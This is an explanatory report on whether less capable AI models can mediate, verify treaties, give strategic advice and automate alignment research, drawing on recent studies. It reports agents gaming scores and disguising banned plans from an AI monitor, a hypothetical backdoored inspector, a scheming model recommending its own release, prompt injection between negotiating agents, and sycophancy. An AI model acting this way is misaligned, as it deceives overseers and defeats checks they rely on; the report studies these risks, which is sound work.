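Developers audit a model to find out whether they can trust it. Two governments using AI to reach an agreement have a further problem, because one of them may have to rely on a model its rival built.

The two governments described earlier would each limit the training of very large models if they could be sure the other was doing the same. Forethought lists three kinds of tools that could help them. Negotiation tools could find terms both would accept. Verification tools could check whether both were keeping to them. Tools for "structured transparency" could monitor each side's data centers and report violations without revealing anything else.

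These jobs require different abilities. A negotiator has to work out what people want from what they are willing to say. An inspector has to understand technical records and detect faked ones. An AI that monitors secret facilities has to do the inspector's job and keep the secrets, even if someone tries to trick it into revealing them.

### Mediating between the two sides

A well-known early experiment is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. It used a language model to find common ground in what people had said and to propose a solution. Experiments like this can require thousands of human participants, so some newer studies have AI play the people in the dispute.

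In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a harder job, in which the mediator listens to a live argument and decides when to speak. AI agents turned real conflicts from eight fields, including international affairs, into role-plays. In each, AI characters with private priorities argued until they agreed, someone walked out, or they reached 100 turns. The researchers kept 40 disputes that had failed three times without a mediator. They then tested eight models as mediators, each under 15 conditions, some with angrier parties or a third disputant.

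The main score is the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removes:

gain = (agreement with mediator − agreement without) / (1 − agreement without)

If the parties reach 40 percent agreement alone and 60 percent with a mediator, the gain is 0.2/0.6, or about 33 percent. The best model did about that well on average.

| Mediator | Average gain, all disputes (%) | Average gain, international disputes (%) |
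|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.9 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.7 | 33.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 21.0 | 15.9 |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 20.4 | 17.7 |
| Solar Pro 3 | 19.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.7 | 18.1 |

Within the Qwen family, the larger model removed nearly twice as much disagreement as the smaller one. Across families, size was a poor predictor of performance, since Nemotron did slightly worse than the much smaller Gemma. Yun and colleagues tested OpenAI's and Google's smaller models but not their flagships, so the results provide little evidence of how well the flagships would mediate. They do suggest that fairly weak models can already help a bit.

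Mediators may help rival governments less than they helped the simulated parties on average. When the simulated parties competed hard for their own interests, the mediators' gains fell by 18.9 to 64.1 points, depending on the model. The score also measures only agreement, and two parties can agree to a treaty that is unfair or unworkable. *ProMediConv* (2026), which tests mediators on 972 Chinese legal disputes, also found persistent limitations in current models.

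An AI mediator probably needs a nearly fixed level of capability, because disputes between people don't become harder to mediate as models improve. If each side brings its own AI adviser, however, the level needed can rise, because the mediator may have to recognize a bluff that a more capable model devised.

### When the mediator is too persuasive

Governments may also have reason to worry about a mediator that is too persuasive. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments at the University of Oxford and AISI with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, and rated it again.

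The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence.

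The AI systems seem to have won mainly by providing more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People were also very bad at telling when their partner was making things up, with a correlation of only 0.05 between their suspicions and the actual share of false claims.

A mediator with this ability could steer both delegations toward the treaty its developer wanted, possibly without either noticing. The same ability would be equally useful to anyone hoping to win politicians over with AI. Real delegations have experts and more time to check claims than people in an online survey. The effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but a minister who has already signed a treaty can't easily withdraw.

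Governments could reduce this risk without choosing a weaker model. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human writing speed and messages of about 55 words, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. If governments required the mediator to keep its messages short and wait while each side fact-checked them, it might therefore lose much of its advantage, though it would still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

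### Bargaining for one side

Each government could instead use its own AI adviser. It would no longer have to trust its rival's model, but it might have to bargain against a rival advised by that model.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows what can happen to the side with the weaker model. In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two runs it secretly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

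For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was $20.05, so the weaker model cost its user about 12 or 13 percent. The users hardly noticed, giving Opus's deals an average fairness rating of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar pattern in simulated sales of cars, electronics and real estate. They compared six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

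Comparisons between companies are less clear. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Within OpenAI's family, the stronger model got a somewhat larger share of the gains. But Alibaba's flagship kept only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to other companies' flagships, compared with 48 percent for Google's. So a government can't assume that the most capable model will be the best negotiator.

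Other studies question whether capability matters much. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistently strong link between a model's size and its performance. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four leading models with human negotiators and concluded that more capable models did not negotiate better. However, four models are too few to establish a trend, and models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability. Project Deal is better evidence because it randomly assigned two models from one company to real users.

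The instructions a model is given can also affect how it negotiates. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people write instructions for the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and ran about 120,000 negotiations between the resulting agents. Friendly agents reached more deals but claimed less for themselves in those deals. Some agents used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the opposing model in their messages. A negotiator has to read its opponent's messages, so a government whose model follows such instructions could reveal the worst terms it would accept.

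### What a weaker negotiator could lose

Liang and Xu separate the value a deal creates from how the parties divide it. The weakest models in their study accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6 percent, and the flagship models never did. So a negotiator needs a fixed level of ability to avoid money-losing deals, but to get a good share of the value it also needs to be about as capable as its opponent.

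Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weak models, which would catch disastrous contracts, but there is no such formula for judging a treaty. Officials could give a simple program a list of terms they will never accept, but the program would miss any danger they hadn't thought of.

When a treaty prevents a catastrophe, losing part of the gains may not matter much. If an agreement is worth 100 to each government, one whose weaker negotiator gives up 13 still gains 87, but it would gain nothing if the talks failed. That government should worry more about loopholes, such as the exception that let both governments suspend inspections during the border standoff. A stronger negotiator might slip in a clause like that, and the other side could lose nearly all the protection it expected.

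Better information doesn't necessarily help a weak negotiator. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price and delivery date. When the researchers told the seller what the buyer valued most, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The seller understood the buyer's priorities but kept making concessions without getting enough in return.

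This weakness would matter less in a mediator, which isn't supposed to win. When both sides knew each other's priorities, their combined score rose about 5 percent, from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where 2 would mean both got everything they wanted.

### Checking compliance

Some verification needs little AI. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10^26 calculations, and a data center has 20,000 chips that can each do 5 × 10^14 useful calculations per second. Together they do 10^19 per second, so a forbidden run would take more than 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. If inspectors can count the chips and confirm that none worked on the same model for that long, they can do the remaining calculations in a spreadsheet.

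The job gets harder if the host cheats, for example by splitting a run between several sites or disguising training as ordinary customer use. An AI that examines the records would then have to recognize the disguise, and a host with a more capable model could design a better one. But no model could make 1,000 of the chips in this example do 10^26 calculations in 116 days. Physical limits like this can keep an older AI inspector useful for longer.

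Better access can also make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that many ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centers can often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 possible mechanisms, including sensors attached to chips and hardware that certifies what a chip has been running. It groups them into six layers and lists research problems that engineers still have to solve.

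Governments also do not have to share an inspector. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would each run their own verification. They could use satellite images and intercepted signals. The draft includes a promise not to interfere with such methods, borrowed from a Cold War missile treaty. Each country could use its best model to analyze what it collects. The rival would not have to trust that model, because it would not have to operate inside the rival's facilities.

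### Inspecting without revealing secrets

Satellite images can't show what a chip is computing. To find out, an inspector may need access to training code and data that the host would never show a rival. Forethought suggests using an AI inspector for this.

The simplest way to limit leaks is to limit what the AI can report. If it runs on a sealed computer and may only answer "compliant" or "not compliant" once a day, it can release at most 365 bits in a year. A large model's files can contain trillions of bits. A 256-bit encryption key would fit within 365 bits, but to send one, the AI would have to give about as many "not compliant" answers as "compliant" ones, which the host would notice. A key would be much easier to hide in a 1,000-word written report.

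Even short answers can be dishonest, because whoever built the AI could have trained it to answer "compliant" whenever a certain phrase appears in the records. The other side could examine the model first, but Anthropic's auditing tests suggest it might well miss the planted behavior.

*AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* argues that no single AI system has to be impartial or trustworthy, because systems with different biases can check one another. If two governments each supply an AI inspector that misses 20 percent of violations, the pair will miss only 4 percent, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. That is unlikely if their developers trained them on similar data. Two inspectors will also raise more false alarms than one, so a single alarm should probably prompt a human inspection before anyone imposes a penalty.

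### A model that both sides can accept

Both governments, not just the developers, need good reason to trust a shared AI mediator or inspector. Solving the alignment problem would not be enough to give them that, because a model that does what its developers intend could still favor the developers' country if they intended it to.

When an AI mediates between rivals, their trust in it can matter more than its ability. Suppose one government would accept up to 12 inspections a year, and the other wants at least 8. In public, the first offers 4 and the second demands 20, so the talks may collapse even though 10 would satisfy both. A mediator that knew both real limits could suggest 10 immediately. Almost any model can find the overlap, but neither government will reveal its limit to a model that might pass it on.

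An older open-weight model may suit this work better than a frontier model. Experts on both sides can study the same copy for months and run it on computers that both have examined. Governments are also more likely to share an old model than a frontier one, since a rival could use the frontier model for other purposes. An open model need not be very weak if the best ones trail the frontier by only a few months on this kind of work, as AISI estimates they do on cyber tasks.

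But neither government can check what advice the other gets in private. Both might agree to use the older model as a mediator while one secretly uses a frontier model to plan its bargaining. The other government would then want its own frontier model to plan its offers and look for loopholes in the mediator's drafts. Weaker models could therefore take on the shared jobs early, but each side's private adviser would still have to be about as capable as its rival's.

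### Threats and permanent commitments

Forethought is wary of tools that make commitments binding. Suppose one government has an AI that will automatically attack its rival's power grid unless the rival gives up its most advanced chips. If nobody can switch the AI off, the threat becomes much more credible, because the government can't back down even if the attack would be disastrous for both. Forethought warns of a race to extort opponents this way, in which each side would want to make its threat first.

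Even a voluntary commitment can be made too early. Two rival governments might permanently divide the world's computing power according to what each owns today, and let an AI enforce the division. Years later they might discover that the split was unjust or prevented important safety research, and be unable to change it. An expiry date would reduce this risk, but it would also give each side a reason to prepare for when the limits end.

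Tools that only help people negotiate carry less of this risk. They are also less likely than automated alignment research to speed up AI development, which was Leike's worry about his own plan. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes negotiation tools as peripheral to AI progress, with very little expected effect on how soon very powerful AI arrives.

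## Whether strategic advice needs the most capable models

A government's private adviser in a negotiation has to keep up with the other side's adviser, but much strategic advice involves no such opponent. When a minister has a week to decide whether to restrict a model after a serious incident, for example, nobody is necessarily trying to outwit the minister's AI. Even then, a poor recommendation could do a lot of damage before anyone realized it was poor, which is a reason to prefer the best adviser available to a weaker, more trusted model.

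Strategic advice is a recommendation about what to do when a lot is at stake and no established procedure settles the matter. It usually draws on information gathering and forecasting, and both are easier to check than the advice itself. If an AI reports that the incident shut down four hospitals, the minister's staff can call the hospitals. If it estimates the chance of another incident within a month, they can soon start scoring its forecasts. But if it recommends restricting the model and the minister agrees, nobody will find out what would have happened otherwise.

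### Why the best model might be necessary

The case against using weaker models goes roughly like this:

1. The most important decisions about AI are new and rarely repeated, so an adviser can't learn from many similar cases.
2. Feedback on them comes late or never.
3. Bad advice can look good.
4. An adviser is therefore worth listening to only if its judgment is excellent, which only the most capable models could offer.
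5. Recognizing excellent judgment is about as hard as judging conceptual alignment research, the kind that people can check only by thinking and arguing.

If all of this is right, strategic advice has no head start over automated alignment research.

There is decent evidence for premise 3. In Anthropic's experimental market, people with weaker models got worse prices but rated their deals as no less fair. In the persuasion experiments at Oxford and AISI, people could hardly tell when an AI was making things up. A minister's staff might have more expertise and a week to check the claims, but they would be judging much harder questions.

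Premises 4 and 5 are less compatible than they seem. If nobody can recognize excellent judgment, nobody can tell whether the most capable model has it. That would be a reason not to take any AI's recommendation on trust, rather than to wait for a better model.

### How well AI can forecast

Forecasting is the best-measured part of strategic advice. The main benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate predictions. It uses Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

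The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) found that GPT-4.5 was the best model tested, scoring 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, where lower is better. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

AI systems may have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, describes systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This is weaker than showing that they are equally good. Google DeepMind's system scored below the superforecasters, and an equally accurate system would fall that far behind by chance about 14 percent of the time. The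 institute also has to estimate how superforecasters would have done on newer questions, because it last collected their predictions in 2024.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas in practice superforecasters discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result. Its more worrying objection is that some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and the AI systems can see the market's price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

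In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster on ForecastBench had beaten market prices. Of the forecasters with enough market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. The superforecasters' median forecast and Cassi's system came close but didn't reliably beat it either. This matters for strategic advice because a minister facing a new kind of decision usually has no market price for an adviser to copy.

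Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a comparison that is harder to pass by copying. A team of ten professional forecasters (the "Pros") answers the same questions as AI bots, which can't see the Pros' answers. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the Pros is

score = 100 × ln(b / p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pros gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 50 percent and the Pros 60 percent, the bots score about −18. A score of zero is a tie.

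| Tournament | Average score of the best bots against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) concludes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros' remaining lead could easily be due to chance, but four of the ten Pros still beat every bot individually.

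On September 5, an AI won a Metaculus seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and that it beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million in total. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered only about four months.

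### How much the model matters

To compare models, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots in spring 2026, which differed almost only in their model or search tool. GPT-5.1 came first with a score of 11.3. OpenAI's o3, the clear winner a year earlier, still came fourth with 8.5, and the margin of error was wide enough that it might have been as good as GPT-5.1.

Metaculus tested eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. If effort made no difference, that would happen only once in 256 tries. GPT-5.1 scored just 4.6 at the standard setting, lower than a year-old model that reasoned for longer.

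The software around the model matters too. Metaculus' best bot, which used a simple prompt, came only 18th in the full tournament. The systems above it often ran several searches, combined different models and checked their own reasoning. But the leading independent developers who answered a survey also used newer models, mostly GPT-5.4. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialized forecasting systems, so good software may help about as much as half a year of progress in the underlying model.

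Lightning Rod (2026), which sells forecasting models, says that a small one running on a single graphics chip performed strongly alongside much larger models on ForecastBench. No independent group seems to have confirmed that it forecasts well more generally. Still, its result and o3's suggest that short-term forecasting doesn't need the newest or largest model.

### Forecasts that advice depends on

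To choose between options, the minister needs to know how each would change the chance of another incident, which requires a conditional forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still worse at conditional forecasting than top superforecasters.

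Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose developers delayed ten of 40 earlier AI releases, and three of those ten models later caused a serious incident, compared with three of the 30 released on time. A forecaster who knows only whether a company delayed its model should then put the chance of an incident at 30 percent if it did and 10 percent if it didn't. But developers probably delayed the models that already worried them, and the delays may have prevented several more incidents, so it would be careless for an adviser to conclude that delays triple the risk.

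Companies that sell AI forecasts know about this problem. In *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, FutureSearch tells customers to use a separate tool when the condition is something they control, because they are then asking about causation, not correlation. But it's hard to test whether such a tool works, because only one of the options ever happens.

The Forecasting Research Institute addresses this problem with Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilization. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on from the same point many times. They can then compare what the decision caused with what an AI forecast. The results should show how much less accurate models are on causal questions than on ordinary ones, though the gap might be larger in the real world.

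Forecasts about AI itself have also been unusually poor, with both human and AI forecasters repeatedly underestimating how fast it would progress. In one example from Astral Codex Ten, forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematics problems, before the end of the year. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which may work badly when a technology is changing so quickly. The errors may also reflect one mistake rather than many, because progress in different areas of AI tends to come together. Either way, an adviser with an excellent record on elections and oil prices deserves less trust on AI policy than its record suggests.

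### Simulated crises

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment in which five language models ran imaginary countries during a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 possible actions. All five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, sometimes to nuclear war.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear powers. Each model could announce one intention and then do something else, and could remember when its opponent had surprised it (Payne 2026, *Shall we play a game?*). The models bluffed, assessed each other's credibility and wrote about 760,000 words of reasoning. None ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure. When threatened, the models escalated more often than they complied.

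This advice could look better than it is. An official who read only the reasoning might have been impressed and not noticed that the model never seriously pursued one of the main ways out.

It's less clear why the models behaved this way. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published in War on the Rocks, describes another group's simulation of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The models avoided war even when the researchers gave Red extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms. But the group ran each version just a few times, and its models could write their own moves rather than pick from a menu, so Red's goal may not fully explain why the results differed from Payne's.

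If the goal matters this much, a better model might not fix the problem. A minister who asks how to win a standoff could get dangerous advice from a very capable adviser, because asking how to win excludes compromise. Even a weaker model could point this out if asked to list the assumptions in the question.

None of these experiments compares stronger and weaker versions of the same model, so they don't show that strategic judgment improves with capability. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out that Payne didn't use the companies' top versions, which might have done better. It also cautions against applying such extreme scenarios to the real world.

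A minister also cannot safely test a model's advice by having another model simulate the result. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that in an open-ended wargame, a language model's text determines both what a leader attempts and what happens next. If the model wrongly predicts that threats work, they will work in the simulation. Matlin thinks that no such game should inform policy without a documented case that it is safe to use, and that for now people should use these games to look for failures in AI advisers.

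### Philosophical arguments and flattery

Some strategic questions are partly philosophical, such as how much risk to strangers a company may accept in return for a benefit. There is little good evidence on how well models handle these questions. METR found that models grade philosophical arguments less well than people do, which is a sign of weakness. But such tests need answers that people already broadly agree on, and the hardest strategic questions have no such answers.

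An adviser can also fail by telling people what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants consistently adjusted their answers to suit the user, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it had made the model too flattering.

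Flattery comes more from training than from a lack of ability. Developers train models partly on what people like, and people like agreement. A more capable model could flatter more if it is better at guessing what the minister already believes. The minister's staff can test any model for flattery fairly easily by describing the same incident in two separate conversations, once as someone who favors restrictions and once as someone who opposes them. If the recommendation changes with the user's opinion, they should ignore it.

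### How a weaker adviser could still help

The argument for needing the best model assumes that people will simply follow the adviser's recommendation. They can use it in other ways.

Suppose a company's chief executive makes the right choice between two options 70 percent of the time, and an AI adviser does so 60 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in 54 percent of cases, and the executive will be right in 78 percent of those. When they disagree, the executive will be right only 61 percent of the time. The executive should never simply defer to the AI, but a disagreement is a useful sign that the decision needs more work. If a closer look raises the executive's success rate in those cases to 75 percent, the overall rate rises from 70 to 76.5 percent.

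An AI that flattered the executive by always agreeing would eliminate this benefit. The executive would still be right only 70 percent of the time, but might feel 78 percent sure. The benefit would also shrink if the executive and the AI made the same mistakes, for example because both had learned from the same misleading articles.

A weaker adviser can also suggest options that nobody had considered. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* proposes using AI to explore very large numbers of possible strategies. Most of the suggestions could be useless and the exercise could still be useful. If an AI proposes 40 options and an official can dismiss each bad one in two minutes, finding a single good option would take at most 80 minutes. This works only if the official can recognize a good option on sight, which is often possible with practical ideas but less often with subtle ones.

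An AI's speed and breadth can partly make up for poor judgment. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) argues that people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. Its author, a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, says an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. To answer one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He admits that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

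The reasons behind a forecast can be more useful than the number. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger asks FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. After five minutes, it gives a 7 percent chance. Nobody can score that forecast for years. But one reason the system gives is that the country doesn't routinely count colds across the whole population, so even a real fall might be hard to prove. Someone funding research on colds could confirm that gap in an afternoon and pay for better counting.

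Most people who make important decisions also lack excellent advisers to compare the AI with. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch's AI takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. A large company or ministry can afford human forecasts for its biggest decisions, but a small country's regulator probably can't. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the AI forecasting startup Mantic has already worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for new regulation.

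A good forecasting record gives some reason to trust an adviser, since it shows that the adviser can weigh evidence and isn't badly overconfident. Forethought adds that AI systems with strong records could help opposing parties agree on what to expect. A record is weaker evidence that the adviser can choose well between options, and no evidence that it is aligned with its users' goals.

### A company deciding whether to delay a release

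Suppose an AI company plans to release a new model in three weeks. In internal tests, the model exceeded its authority in 12 of 300 runs. The company could release it on time or delay it for six weeks of further testing. If the company asked an AI which to choose, it would be combining several questions of very different difficulty into one.

| Question | How the company could check the answer | Would a weaker model be good enough? |
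|---|---|---|
| What happened in the 12 runs? | Read the transcripts | Yes |
| What did other companies do after similar results? | Look up the sources | Yes |
| Will a rival release a similar model within six weeks? | Wait six weeks | Probably, though forecasts about AI have been poor |
| What else could the company do? | Have staff judge each suggestion | Often |
| Did the model hide worse behavior in the other 288 runs? | Plant known flaws in test models and see how many the auditor finds | Perhaps not, if the new model is much more capable |
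| How much would a delay reduce the chance of a serious incident? | Only partly, because the company sees just one outcome | Not reliably |
| How much should harm to outsiders count? | No test exists | No, and a stronger model might not be either |

The difficult questions don't always need precise answers. Suppose a delay would cost the company $60 million and a serious incident would cost it $2 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an incident by more than 3 percentage points, a calculation any current model can do. If the safety staff estimate the reduction at anywhere from 5 to 15 points, they can recommend a delay without settling their disagreement. If their estimates range from 1 to 10, the decision depends on who is right, and better judgment would be valuable.

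The $2 billion covers only the company's own losses. If the harm to everyone affected by an incident would total $20 billion, a reduction of just 0.3 points would justify the delay. The ethical question in the last row of the table could matter more than any of the forecasts. A weaker model can show the company how much the decision depends on this question, but the people in charge still have to answer it.

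The table could also be missing a consideration. The company's own staff might keep using the model during a six-week delay, so the delay would protect customers without removing the risk from internal use. The July breach of Hugging Face, for instance, began inside an OpenAI test. A weaker model might not think of this risk, but a manager can easily see why it matters once anyone mentions it. Other missing considerations may be so unfamiliar that the manager would dismiss them. An adviser with much better judgment would have an advantage in those cases, provided it could also explain its reasoning well enough for someone to believe it.

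Another problem with asking the most capable model in this case is that it may be the one the company is thinking of releasing. A scheming model would have a reason to recommend its own release and to make the evidence look better than it was. An older model that the company has studied for a year would probably give less insightful advice, but the company would have better grounds to believe the advice was honest.

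## How much capability automated alignment research needs

AI can be used for defense, evaluation and advice before it can be used for alignment research only if alignment research needs a more capable AI than they do. But by the summer of 2026, AI agents were already doing some kinds of alignment research with little human help.

An alignment MVP has to do all of alignment research, so it must be capable enough to do the hardest part. The easier parts may need far less capability.

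Suppose a chatbot agrees with users even when they are wrong. Researchers have to run experiments to find training that improves its score on a test for flattery. If the known methods fail, they have to invent a new one. They also have to decide whether the score measures what they care about, since a chatbot that contradicts everybody might do well on a badly designed test.

### Running experiments

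AI systems have become good at running experiments. In a test called CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test 15 months later.

New research involves more troubleshooting. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and rented graphics chips. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and worked out why four rented machines kept crashing. People had to repair one fault in the software that ran the agents, but the agents did the rest of the engineering. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who answered a question about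 this had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The work seemed to need a fairly recent model. In an early trial, GPT-5.3 Codex couldn't use the same software effectively. Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers when Kirgis and colleagues turned off its step-by-step reasoning.

### Improving a measured behavior

In April, Anthropic tested whether agents could find better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. People may face a similar problem when they supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The score was

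score = (student − teacher) / (student's full ability − teacher)

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment on methods for training one AI model with another as its teacher. Scores ran from 0, if the student ended up no better than its teacher, to 1, if it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000. But the teacher and student were tiny open models, and when Anthropic tried the winning method on its own Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

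A larger project that Anthropic published in August had broader success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, including flattery, deception and power seeking.

For each failure, other agents first surveyed the literature. Five research agents then worked in parallel on a small open model. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and submitted its code to an AI monitor, which rejected methods that copied a stronger model or used test data. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the scores and the code before they tried again. This continued for up to 48 hours.

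Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 90 percent of one gap and 10 percent of the other would score √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30 percent, while one that closed half of each gap would score 50 percent. A method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks would score zero. An agent therefore gained little from a trick that worked on only one test.

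The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. For all ten failures, they also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

It is less clear whether the training reduced general ability. All ten models followed instructions less accurately after training, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These drops could be due to chance, but the experiment could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

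Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. On three of the failures, no human idea improved every benchmark without failing the check on general ability, though a second attempt might have fixed that.

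The AI result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflated it. If all 150 were equally good and random errors typically moved a score by three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high.

In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version it produced scored 65 percent on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

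Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples to get that close, but it had repeatedly tested its attempts against the same audit, so the score may overstate how much its student improved in other situations. The audit also doesn't measure failures outside the ten. If the approach works more widely, a company could use an older model it trusts to align a newer one it doesn't trust yet, and alignment research would share one of the main advantages people claim for the other safety uses. However, Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than its student, so the experiment doesn't show how far behind the older model could be.

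Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these 39 attempts. The rules were clear enough for a monitor to enforce, and the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, whereas a scheming agent would.

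### Inventing methods

The agents got these results without much originality. On flattery, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, which builds on a 2023 approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the best flattery result fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent of the gap. Each figure comes from a single run, so the true effect could be quite different.

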